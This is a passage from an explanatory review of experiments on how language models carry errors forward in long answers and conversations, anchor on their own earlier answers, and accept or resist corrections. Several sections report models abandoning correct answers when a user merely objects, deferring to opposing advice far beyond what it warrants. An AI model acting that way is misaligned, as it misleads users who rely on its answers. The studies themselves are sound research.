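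The models wrote long answers to prompts from LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual questions. A Claude model with web search split each answer into claims and marked each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti compared how often a claim was unsupported after an unsupported claim with how often it was unsupported after a supported one. The ratio of the two rates is the relative risk. A value of 1 would mean that errors do not cluster.

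If a model knows one topic well and another badly, its errors will cluster even when early errors don't cause later ones. To reduce this problem, the main comparison uses only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
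| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

The relative risk rises with every increase in size, but the difference in percentage points hardly changes from the 1.7B model upwards. From there on, the relative risk grows because the error rate after a supported claim falls. The smallest model is wrong 74% of the time after a supported claim, so its relative risk could not exceed 1.35 even if it were wrong after every unsupported one. The larger models make fewer errors after both supported and unsupported claims.

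The trend also depends on how the software picks tokens. In a smaller test with 32 prompts, where it always chose the most likely token, the relative risk was 1.43 for the 0.6B model, peaked at 2.14 for the 4B model, and was 1.79 for the 14B model. Errors clustered at every size, but the clustering did not increase steadily with model size.

Chakrabarti also measured how error rates change between the start and end of an answer. The paper reports the starting rate and the relative increase, which together give an approximate rate at the end. The figures for LongFact++ are below.

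| Qwen3 model | Error rate at the start | Relative increase | Error rate at the end | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | about 72% | 9 |
| 1.7B | 38% | 49% | about 57% | 19 |
| 4B | 27% | 87% | about 49% | 23 |
| 8B | 21% | 97% | about 42% | 20 |
| 14B | 19% | 82% | about 34% | 15 |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | about 28% | 17 |

The 32B model's error rate more than doubles during an answer, while the 0.6B model's rises by a seventh. But the 32B model still makes far fewer errors at the end of its answers than the 0.6B model makes at the start. The increase in percentage points is largest for the 4B model, so it does not grow steadily with model size.

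The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in this decline, comes from biographies, where the error rate rose by 5.8% in relative terms for the 1.7B model and 229.6% for the 32B model. But the 1.7B model's error rate started at 90%, so it could not have risen by more than 11% in relative terms. The results mean that a user has more reason to doubt the later claims in a long answer than the first ones, and that a larger model is still the better choice.

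None of these comparisons shows that one false claim causes the next. An answer about a scientist may move from her well-known discoveries to her obscure early career, and the model may make several errors in a row in the second part only because it lacks knowledge of that period. Limiting the comparison to mixed answers does not rule this out.

Chakrabarti therefore also intervened while the models were writing. A larger model, which the paper calls the oracle, judged each possible next token *x*. The gap between the two models is

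δ(*x*) = log *p*_M(*x*) − log *p*_O(*x*),

where *p*_M is the probability from the model being tested and *p*_O the probability from the oracle. The intervention made tokens with an unusually high or low gap less likely, while keeping the average gap the same. Over the rest of the answer, the share of unsupported claims fell by 35 to 74%, depending on the model. For Qwen3 8B it went from 35% to 13%.

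This is evidence that changing how a model picks its words can prevent errors without retraining. It is weaker evidence about snowballing, because the false claim stayed in the text. The oracle's judgements also determined which tokens became less likely, so some of the improvement may come from information in those judgements. The results come from about 20 answers for four of the six models and about 85 for the other two, and the paper reports the best of several settings for each model.

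A second version intervened only between one unsupported claim and the next. It prevented 33 to 39% of the second errors for Qwen3 8B and 50 to 52% for Qwen3 4B. But the test included only cases where the second claim had been wrong, so regenerating that claim would correct some of them by chance. In the table of relative risks, a claim that follows an error is supported 50% of the time for the 8B model and 40% for the 4B model. Regenerating the claim without the intervention might therefore have prevented about as many errors, although the selected answers may have been on harder topics than average.

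A more direct test would replace the first false claim with a true one and change nothing else, much as Sinha and colleagues did with the running totals. It would also need to include reasoning models, since planted errors did not affect the ones Sinha and colleagues tested, and Chakrabarti tested none.

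## Experiments that show or hide a model's earlier answer

The planted sums show that errors in a model's earlier text can lead to new errors, but not whether a model holds on to an answer because it gave that answer itself. Testing this requires two copies of the same conversation, one with the model's answer and one without. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, ran a series of experiments based on this comparison.

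### The two-turn experiment

A model first answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt then repeated the question, gave advice supposedly from another language model, and asked for a final answer. The adviser did not exist, and the experimenters wrote the advice themselves. They varied three things in the second prompt: whether the model's first answer was visible or replaced with "xx"; whether the advice agreed with that answer, picked the other option, or gave no answer; and the adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations.

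Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they remember what they have just said. With a language model, the experimenters can delete the answer and still know what it was. They can also read the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the two options, without having the model state it in the conversation. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled these probabilities to match Gemma's accuracy, about 76%, as closely as they could.

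According to the July 2025 preprint of the study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026, Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when it could not see them and 13.1% when it could. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. It never changed a visible answer when the adviser agreed or gave no answer. The paper calls this pattern a choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to favour an option one has already chosen.

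Part of the difference is harmless. The averages imply that Gemma changed roughly 12% of its hidden answers when the adviser gave no answer. A model that is unsure can choose differently the second time because of random sampling. These changes stopped when Gemma could see its first answer, which is what most users would want.

The rise in confidence is harder to justify. Seeing its answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on average, although the answer contained no new information. On a question where Gemma started at 0.75, this would take it to 0.96, higher than the 0.90 it would reach by counting its own answer as a second adviser's vote. To reach 0.96, it would have to treat the answer as coming from an independent adviser who is right 89% of the time. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a similar problem with the confidence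 that models state in words.

### Overreaction to opposing advice

When its earlier answer was hidden, Gemma made the opposite mistake and switched too easily. Kumaran and colleagues measured the confidence level below which it switched more often than not. Under Bayes' rule, that level should equal the adviser's accuracy.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Gemma should switch below | Gemma usually switched below |
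|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser that is right half the time on such questions is guessing, so its advice should have no effect. Gemma still followed the advice in most cases where its own confidence was below 0.77.

Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far. When Gemma could see its earlier answer, the figure for opposing advice was still 2.0 after the experimenters subtracted the boost from seeing it. The experimenters suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential, but they did not test this. General agreeableness would not explain why only opposing advice had such a large effect.

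The two biases partly cancel. In the earlier example, where the model is 75% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time, disagreement should lower the model's confidence by 0.19, to 0.56. If the model overreacts by a factor of 2.58, its confidence falls to 0.27 and it wrongly switches answers. If it can see its answer, it overreacts by a factor of 2 but gains 0.21, so its confidence ends at about 0.59, close to the correct 0.56.

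These are averages applied to a single case, but the measured confidence follows the same pattern. After opposing advice, hiding the model's answer replaced slight average overconfidence with much larger underconfidence. Gemma's confidence was on average 0.09 too high when its answer was visible and 0.30 too low when it was hidden. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, confidence was 0.01 too high with the answer visible and 0.34 too low with it hidden. Errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages, so 0.01 does not mean that the model's confidence was accurate in each case.

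Three more models showed the bias, although it protected their answers to very different degrees.

| Model | Hidden answers changed after opposing advice | Visible answers changed after opposing advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible, so seeing the answer clearly mattered. But when it received opposing advice, it switched almost as often whether its answer was hidden or visible. The result for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, comes from only 150 questions per condition. A fifth model, DeepSeek's 7B chat model, changed its answers more often after agreement (47%) than after disagreement (34%). It evidently could not use the advice, and the experimenters did not analyse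 it further.

A related bias appears when models judge options instead of answering questions. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports that models may recall or rate options in ways that favour their first choice. The study covers 19 models and uses tasks adapted from human studies.

### Three control experiments

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was copying its old answer without rereading the question. They asked it which of two two-digit numbers is even, a task it always gets right, and in some runs replaced its first answer with the wrong number. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and only 8.8% of its own right ones, so it was reading the question.

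This is also evidence against a strong form of coherent continuation, in which a model sticks to any answer in its own turn, however obvious the mistake. There may still be a weaker pull towards coherence, because the model kept a quarter of the planted answers even on this easy task. But that figure is an average across every type of advice, so the adviser may have supported some of those answers.

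The second control tested whether the bias arises because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. The experimenters invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the facts were in the prompt along with any visible earlier answer. The model changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and 17.2% of the time when it was visible. The bias therefore does not depend on a conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training.

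Facts learned in training can't explain the resistance here either, because the model had never seen these cities. The main experiment also suggests that firm knowledge wasn't the cause. If it had been, the resistance should have remained when the answer was hidden, but Gemma gave up 85% of its hidden answers when the adviser disagreed. The questions were about obscure latitudes, however, and a model may resist on well-known facts whether or not it sees its earlier answer.

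The experiment with invented cities also tests the idea that a model uses its old answer as a substitute for evidence it no longer has. The list of latitudes was in the prompt both times, so no evidence was missing, and the bias should have shrunk if this idea is right. The preprint contradicts itself on whether it did. According to the main text, the bias did not differ significantly from the original experiment, but according to a figure caption it was significantly lower. The gap between hidden and visible answers was 16 points, compared with 19 in the original.

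In the third control, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and the model changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. The anchoring effect of a visible answer therefore depends on its source. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency.

But besides changing the owner of the answer, the prompt listed the other model's accuracy as unknown, which the main experiment never did for Gemma's own answers. A model has good reason to give little weight to an answer of unknown quality. To isolate ownership, the prompt would have to give the same accuracy for both sources. The result also fits coherent continuation, and it does not show whether a model gives its own answer more weight than one from an equally accurate source.

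Training a model to resist objections cannot explain the whole bias, because Gemma's confidence rose even when nobody objected. Such training might still make a model more resistant when somebody does object.

### Limits of the two-turn design

The adviser's answers did not depend on which answer was correct. Opposing advice was correct only when Gemma's first answer was wrong, about a quarter of the time, even if the prompt called the adviser 90% accurate. The experiment therefore tests how a model responds to what it has been told about an adviser, not whether it ends up with more right answers. The reported rates also combine right and wrong first answers, so the 61% of visible answers that Gemma kept against opposing advice is not a rate of over-stubbornness.

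The adviser also never gave a reason, and the model could not offer a third answer, ask a question or hedge. Gemma replied with a single letter, without reasoning first. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

The bias also appears in questions that are not about latitudes and that have more than two options. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The statistical model predicted Gemma's final confidence and changes of answer from the starting confidence, the advice, and whether the first answer was visible. It also closely matched Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems, which it had not been fitted to.

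### When the task arrives in pieces

Users often start with a vague request and add details later, so a model that has already answered has to revise its answer. Laban et al. (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces.

One of their problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per turn. If a model answers before the user mentions the melting in the last turn, its answer will be three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because melting leaves Jay with a gain of only 12 snowballs an hour.

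GPT-4o mini played the user. In tasks such as this one, the conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly or the user had no facts left to reveal. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six tasks, including programming, database queries and mathematics. They presented each instruction to each model in three ways, ten times each, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

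Scores fell by a relative 39% on average when the instruction arrived in pieces. The loss ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to about 50% for OLMo-2 13B. When the models received the same pieces as a single list, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Most of the decline was in reliability. For each instruction, the researchers used the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores to represent its best and worst runs. The best runs scored 16% lower, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could usually still solve the task but often failed to, as one would expect if a chance early mistake caused more mistakes later in the conversation. At temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness, the gap was still around 30 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

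The number of turns alone does not cause the loss. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini got worse in a translation task where each turn added two sentences to a German document. Unlike a fact about melting snowballs, which changes the whole answer, a new sentence leaves the earlier translations as they were.

### Answering too early

Laban and Hayashi grouped the programming and mathematics conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. Scores averaged 31 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored lower when they attempted an answer early, even though an early start leaves more chances to try again.

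This comparison does not prove that early answers cause the failures, because the instructions that lead a model to guess early may also be harder. The grouping may also distort the comparison. Each conversation ended with the first correct answer, so if the researchers measured timing against the conversation's actual length, a model that succeeded at its first attempt would always count as having waited until the end.

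The length of the answers is more direct evidence that models build on their earlier attempts. Final answers in the split conversations were 20 to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even among fully correct programs, those from split conversations averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 for those written from the complete instruction. The models seem to have patched their first attempts instead of starting again.

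Reasoning models did no better, with OpenAI's o3 losing 36% and DeepSeek R1 losing 39%. But reasoning had protected Qwen3 models from planted errors in the running-total task. The difference may be because each turn of the running total requires a new calculation, while in a split task the model already has a draft of the requested answer. The two reasoning models also wrote replies a third longer than the others, and Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

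An experimenter can test the role of early answers by blocking them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) did this with logic problems that lacked three necessary facts. The software rejected any answer given before the model had asked three questions and prompted the model to ask again. Performance improved, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the models had an ability they did not use unprompted. But a rejection also indicates to the model that it lacks information, so the gain may not come only from keeping a bad answer out of the conversation.

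### Other reasons for the loss

A model may fail at a task split across turns without being attached to its first answer. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users never correct a model's wrong assumptions, though a real user might. It argues that early assumptions are not simply mistakes, and that the main problem is a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret what they write. Rewriting the user's input recovered much of the lost performance. This result is compatible with anchoring, because clearer input could prevent the first wrong answer or help the model abandon it.

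*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) gives stronger evidence that at least part of the problem has a separate cause, confusion about which instructions still apply. Across eight models, spreading a task over several turns lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points. When somebody also proposed a change to the task, accuracy fell by a further 6 points if the user accepted the change and 8 points if the user rejected it. Models that merely kept to the original task should not have lost accuracy when the change was rejected. The losses were nearly as large when the whole exchange appeared in a single message, where the model had no earlier answer of its own to repeat.

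The same paper shows that models can avoid the loss. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at least 85% accurate in every multi-turn programming condition, although models did worse on database queries, tool commands and mathematics.

Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate their own behaviour on complete instructions. The models also learned not to answer while information was missing. The paper concludes that this training largely closes the performance gap between incomplete and complete instructions, though it tested only about 100 instructions per task.

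### Removing the model's earlier replies

If a model's own replies lower its accuracy, removing them should help. Huang and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems split in the same way, keeping the user's messages and replacing each earlier reply with a placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the failures this fixed, the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through to its final answer.

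*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. The researchers regenerated only the last reply in finished conversations, with or without the earlier replies in view. The table also includes a test in which a model must solve a customer's phone problem by running diagnostic tools.

| Model | Split tasks, full history | Split tasks, own replies removed | Phone support, full history | Phone support, own replies removed |
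|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 75% | 68% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% | 68% | 79% | 0% |

The gains on split tasks are probably larger than they would be for typical instructions, because the researchers selected difficult ones. On a full, unfiltered set of database questions, removing GPT-5.4 mini's earlier replies raised its accuracy from 56% to 69%.

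The zeros occurred because the results of the diagnostic tools were stored only in the model's own turns, so a model that lost those turns kept running the same tests until it reached its step limit. Deleting the model's turns works best on split tasks, because the user's messages contain everything needed for the answer. A model asked to shorten its second paragraph, however, needs to see that paragraph.

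Real conversations fall between these extremes. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36% of later messages in real chats can be answered without any history. Removing all the model's replies modestly lowered the quality of its answers, as judged by GPT-5. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full reply.

They also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for signs that earlier replies had distorted later ones. It flagged 14% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. In the most common type, which is also the closest to over-stubbornness, the model followed its earlier reply although the user had corrected it or asked for something different. There were 39 such cases, about 5% of all replies.

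When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the flagged replies, none of the 96 cases showed the problem. Length alone is therefore an unlikely cause. But the replacement also removed the errors a model could have carried over, and some of the flagged problems might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it. Like the ownership control, this suggests that models treat whatever appears in their own turns as their own writing.

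Most of what a model has written does no harm. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* removed 111 passages, one at a time, from the model's replies in 30 conversations and regenerated the last reply many times. On average, accuracy rose by only two percentage points. But for 16 of the passages, removal raised or lowered accuracy by at least 25 points, while chance alone would produce about nine such changes. Deleting everything therefore removes useful passages along with harmful ones. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes a chat interface that lets users choose which earlier turns to correct or delete.

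### Restating the task or starting again

A user can also repeat all the information. Laban and Hayashi compared several ways of doing this, using four of their tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one list, new conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
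| One piece per turn, then all pieces again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the second and last rows, the model has the complete list when it gives its final answer. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the list came at the end of the old conversation than when it opened a new one, and GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower. Restating everything recovered only about half of what the models had lost, even though it gave them an extra attempt. The comparison does not separate the effect of the model's earlier answers from that of the user's scattered messages, since both remained in the conversation.

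Starting again with all the information therefore restores nearly all of the performance on these tasks, and Laban and Hayashi advise users to do so. As a shortcut, they suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it and pasting the result into a new conversation. They did not test this shortcut, and later results give reason to doubt that it works.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* automates the restart. A second model, the analyser, compiles the task from the user's messages and checks the earlier replies against it. The software can then rebuild the conversation around the compiled task. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's score on the unselected database questions from 56% to 76%.

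The researchers tested a simpler version, which adds the analyser's notes to the existing conversation. Letting the analyser see the earlier replies while it compiled the task lowered accuracy from 80% to 40% in mathematics and from 53% to 11% in programming, below the results with no analyser (60% and 16%). Telling the analyser to rely only on what the user had said did not fully restore accuracy. These are single runs on small sets of difficult problems, but the drops are large.

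Faithful summaries did not help either. When a model condensed the history and was told to preserve its content, accuracy on the database questions was 53% or lower, compared with 56% for the untouched conversation. The researchers checked 340 summaries and found none that mentioned an error in the earlier replies. A user who wants to start again is probably better off compiling the list from their own messages than asking the model to do it in the old conversation.

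## Experiments in which the model is given a valid correction

Testing whether a model refuses valid corrections requires corrections that are true and address the model's mistake. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten rounds of such corrections. The models still often failed to reach the right answer, which the paper calls feedback friction. By contrast, nobody told the model that its answer was wrong in Laban and Hayashi's conversations, and the adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments disagreed but gave no reason and was often wrong.

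### Help from a model that knows the answer

One model, the solver, answered a question. If the answer was wrong, a second model wrote feedback. In the main experiment, the second model was GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, a worked solution if the task came with one, and all the solver's earlier attempts. It was told to identify the faulty steps or explain how to reach the answer without revealing it. The solver then saw the question again, along with its attempts and the feedback on each. This repeated until the solver answered correctly or reached the round limit.

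A filter masked the answer if the feedback revealed it. In multiplication problems, it also masked the intermediate products, because otherwise the solver would only have had to add them.

The nine tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice questions (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions), and five-digit multiplication, once in ordinary arithmetic and once under the rules of base 16. The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, all released by spring 2025.

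Only wrong answers received feedback, so a solver could never lose a right answer by giving in. Model B in the first section, which changes every answer when a user objects, would not be penalized here. The design isolates the failure to accept valid corrections, but it cannot show whether a solver that accepts them would also accept false corrections.

### How far the models fell short

Jiang and colleagues compared each solver's accuracy with a ceiling, the accuracy it would have reached by making full use of the feedback. The ceiling was lower where the feedback was poor. According to the preprint, accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the ceiling.

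On AIME, even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 percentage points below their ceilings, or about five to seven of the 30 problems. On GPQA the gap was 3 to 8 points. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no solver got more than 20% of the base-16 problems right. With extended thinking, Claude solved about half of the AIME problems on the first attempt, compared with 20 to 35% for the other solvers, but it also levelled off well below its ceiling.

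The solvers did use much of the feedback. In a comparison limited to the Llama models, some runs told the solver only that its answer was incorrect, without detailed comments. Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy on AIME was about 47% in those runs and 73% with detailed feedback. On GPQA, the corresponding figures were about 86% and 96.5%.

The researchers had another model, o4-mini, read the exchanges in which questions remained unsolved and label the cause of each failure. Two people checked a sample of 50 errors per task and agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels.

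| Task | Solver | Resistance to feedback | Faulty feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 with thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 with thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 with thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
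| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 with thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these percentages come from very few questions. For example, a six-to-one split of seven questions would give the 85.7% and 14.3%.

Faulty feedback was a problem on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, where the feedback model had the right answer but no worked solution. On one question about fire insurance, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly wrote in its feedback to the solver that the insurer's duty to pay depended on the homeowner's premiums. According to o4-mini, the correct option was based on the opposite principle, so the feedback led the solver away from it.

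### Refusing to change or failing to solve

The label "resistance" covers more than stubbornness. The instructions to o4-mini define it as a failure to incorporate feedback properly, which fits both a solver that repeats its old answer and one that follows the advice but makes a new mistake and gets a different wrong answer. The second solver is not stubborn and may be unable to do the problem. Inability is the most likely explanation for the base-16 results. On trivia questions, a hint may not help a model that never learned the fact.

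Multiple-choice questions separate the two better, because a solver can reach the right answer by elimination, without understanding the subject. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would answer every question correctly by the fourth attempt. A solver that is still wrong after ten attempts must have repeated rejected options at least seven times, unless some of its replies contained no readable choice.

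Llama 4 Maverick left about 14% of the GPQA questions unsolved when the only feedback was that its answer was incorrect. Even if it had got every question wrong at first, nine random guesses would have left only 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, unsolved. Because Maverick did worse than chance, inability to do the science cannot explain the result. Jiang and colleagues also observed that on MMLU and MMLU Pro, models often stayed with one or two options across several rounds of feedback.

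The Llama models ran at temperature zero, which could encourage repetition, so the researchers raised the temperature by 0.15 each round for Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The two models' answers became more varied but hardly more accurate.

Blocking repeated answers worked better. At the higher temperatures, the solver produced 25 answers per round, and the software discarded any the solver had already given and chose one of the rest at random. If all 25 were repeats, it chose one of them. Accuracy improved on both multiple-choice and open questions, so repetition had been part of the problem, but every task still fell short of its ceiling. On a multiple-choice question with no more than ten options, a solver can fail only if, in at least one round, none of its 25 answers is a readable new choice, so the preference for a rejected option can evidently be very strong.

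A model may still have good reason to keep an answer that was marked wrong. In the paper's example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. Scout then received feedback to look for the crop that had really come first, but it chose wheat again and described Borlaug's work in more detail. Wheat is defensible because Borlaug began breeding it in Mexico in the 1940s, about twenty years before high-yielding rice reached farmers. If the answer key is wrong, the feedback was not a valid correction and Scout was right to keep its answer.

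Mistakes in the answer keys probably don't explain most of the models' resistance to correction. A wrong key should make every good model fail the same question, but Jiang and colleagues found little overlap between the questions that different models still failed after correction. This finding also counts against the idea that those questions were too hard for any model.

### What predicts resistance

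If a model resists correction because it learned something firmly in training, it should resist more on familiar subjects. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 on PopQA, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often the people and things in each question appeared in the training data. They found no consistent pattern. Resistance also did not depend much on the number of reasoning steps a problem required.

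The paper's account of confidence changed between versions. The preprint measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in a solver's first answer to 450 multiplication problems, found no significant correlation with final accuracy, and ruled out confidence as a cause of resistance to correction. In the published abstract, Jiang and colleagues instead use semantic entropy, which is low when a model's repeated answers to a question agree in meaning. They report that answers given with high confidence by this measure were more resistant to correction.

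The difference between the measures may explain the change. A long calculation can consist of highly predictable tokens and still end in a different number each time, so the average token probability is a poor guide to how consistent the final answer is. Semantic entropy is closer to the theory's concept of confidence in an answer.

Models resist correction more when they are confident in an answer, as the explanation based on firm learning predicts. Bayes' rule also justifies this, up to a point. The solver was told that the comments were feedback on its earlier attempts, but not that their source had the answer key. If it had known this, it should have accepted the correction at once, however confident it was. Without that information, some resistance in the first round was reasonable, but ten rounds of the same message should have persuaded all but the most confident solver that something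 was wrong.

The solver's own earlier answers were in the prompt in every round after the first, but the experiment does not test whether they contributed. An experimenter could measure their effect by giving a solver the same hints without its failed attempts, much as Kumaran and colleagues compared hidden and visible answers.

### Objections that carry no information

Users often object to an answer while giving the model far less help than GPT-4.1 mini did. Saadat and Nemzer asked four models 200 questions on mathematics and reasoning, then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with "You are wrong!" or, in a separate run, "Are you sure?". Their counts show how often each challenge led the models to correct a wrong answer (the correction rate) or abandon a right one (the cave rate).

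| Model | "You are wrong!": wrong answers put right | "You are wrong!": right answers abandoned | "Are you sure?": wrong answers put right | "Are you sure?": right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 31 (35%) | 14 of 169 (8%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 2 of 169 (1%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 67 (16%) | 30 of 133 (23%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 72 of 133 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 of 69 (16%) | 93 of 131 (71%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 9 of 131 (7%) |
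| Llama 4 Scout | 18 of 127 (14%) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 6 of 73 (8%) |

After being told that they were wrong, three of the four models corrected only about one in six or seven of their wrong answers. The rest were not necessarily cases of over-stubbornness, because a model may have replaced one wrong answer with another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71% of its right answers under the same challenge. If it changed its wrong answers equally often, it changed about 49 of the 69, and 38 of those changes led to another wrong answer. The table cannot confirm this, because Saadat and Nemzer recorded only whether the second answer was right, not whether it differed from the first. Lachenmaier and colleagues did record this, and found that GPT-4o mostly repeated its wrong answers while Mistral 7B mostly replaced them.

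Gemini's higher correction rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 31 wrong answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 53%. Gemini was the most accurate of the four models, so the questions it got wrong were probably harder on average than the ones the other models got wrong. Some of the corrections might also have occurred without any objection, just from answering a second time. A run in which the user only repeats the question would show how many.

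The wording of a challenge affected GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in opposite ways. "You are wrong!" is a stronger claim than "Are you sure?", so it should change a model's answers at least as often. Claude did abandon far more right answers when told it was wrong, but GPT-5.2 abandoned more than twice as many after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong!". A model's firmness under one challenge therefore does not reliably predict its firmness under another.

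Saadat and Nemzer's summary score hides these differences because it averages accuracy before and after the challenge. When the challenge is "You are wrong!", Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy falls from 65.5% to 24.5%, for a score of 45, while Llama 4 Scout's rises from 36.5% to 38.5%, for a score of 37.5. Claude ranks higher despite the drop because its first answers were more often right.

### Corrections that name the right answer

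Models have an easier task when the user supplies the correct answer, because they only have to recognise it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. About half of the original answers were wrong, and in those cases the conflicting answer was always correct.

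In one example, Llama 4 Maverick had to identify the fallacy in answering an argument with a sarcastic "Yeah, right". It rejected "horse laugh" because it didn't recognise this as a standard term, and chose "appeal to indignation". DeepSeek V3 had chosen "horse laugh" and explained that the reply ridicules the argument instead of addressing it. The user's rebuttal gave DeepSeek V3's full explanation, a shortened version of it, or only the answer. Other rebuttals were more casual, such as "The answer should be C."

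Models accepted rebuttals more often when the rebuttals included detailed reasoning, which is sensible if the models evaluate the reasoning. But this effect also held when the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. Models accepted casual rebuttals more readily than formal critiques, even when the casual rebuttals gave no reason.

Kim and Khashabi also showed each model the two answers side by side and asked it to choose the more accurate one. Models were more likely to choose the conflicting answer when it came as a user's rebuttal than when they saw both answers together. If a model favored its own answers, it should choose the conflicting answer less often in the conversation, because only there is the first answer presented as its own. Any such preference was evidently weaker than the tendency to defer to the user. GPT-4o behaved similarly in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, where it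 changed most of its answers after receiving opposing advice, even when its original answers were visible.

In an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues using physics questions, a model accepted a correction on its merits. One question was how fast a basketball is moving after rolling down a ramp one metre high. The best answer, 3.4 metres per second, treats the ball as a hollow sphere. Treating it as solid gives 3.7, and ignoring its rotation gives 4.4. When asked directly, GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting chose 4.4 all 40 times.

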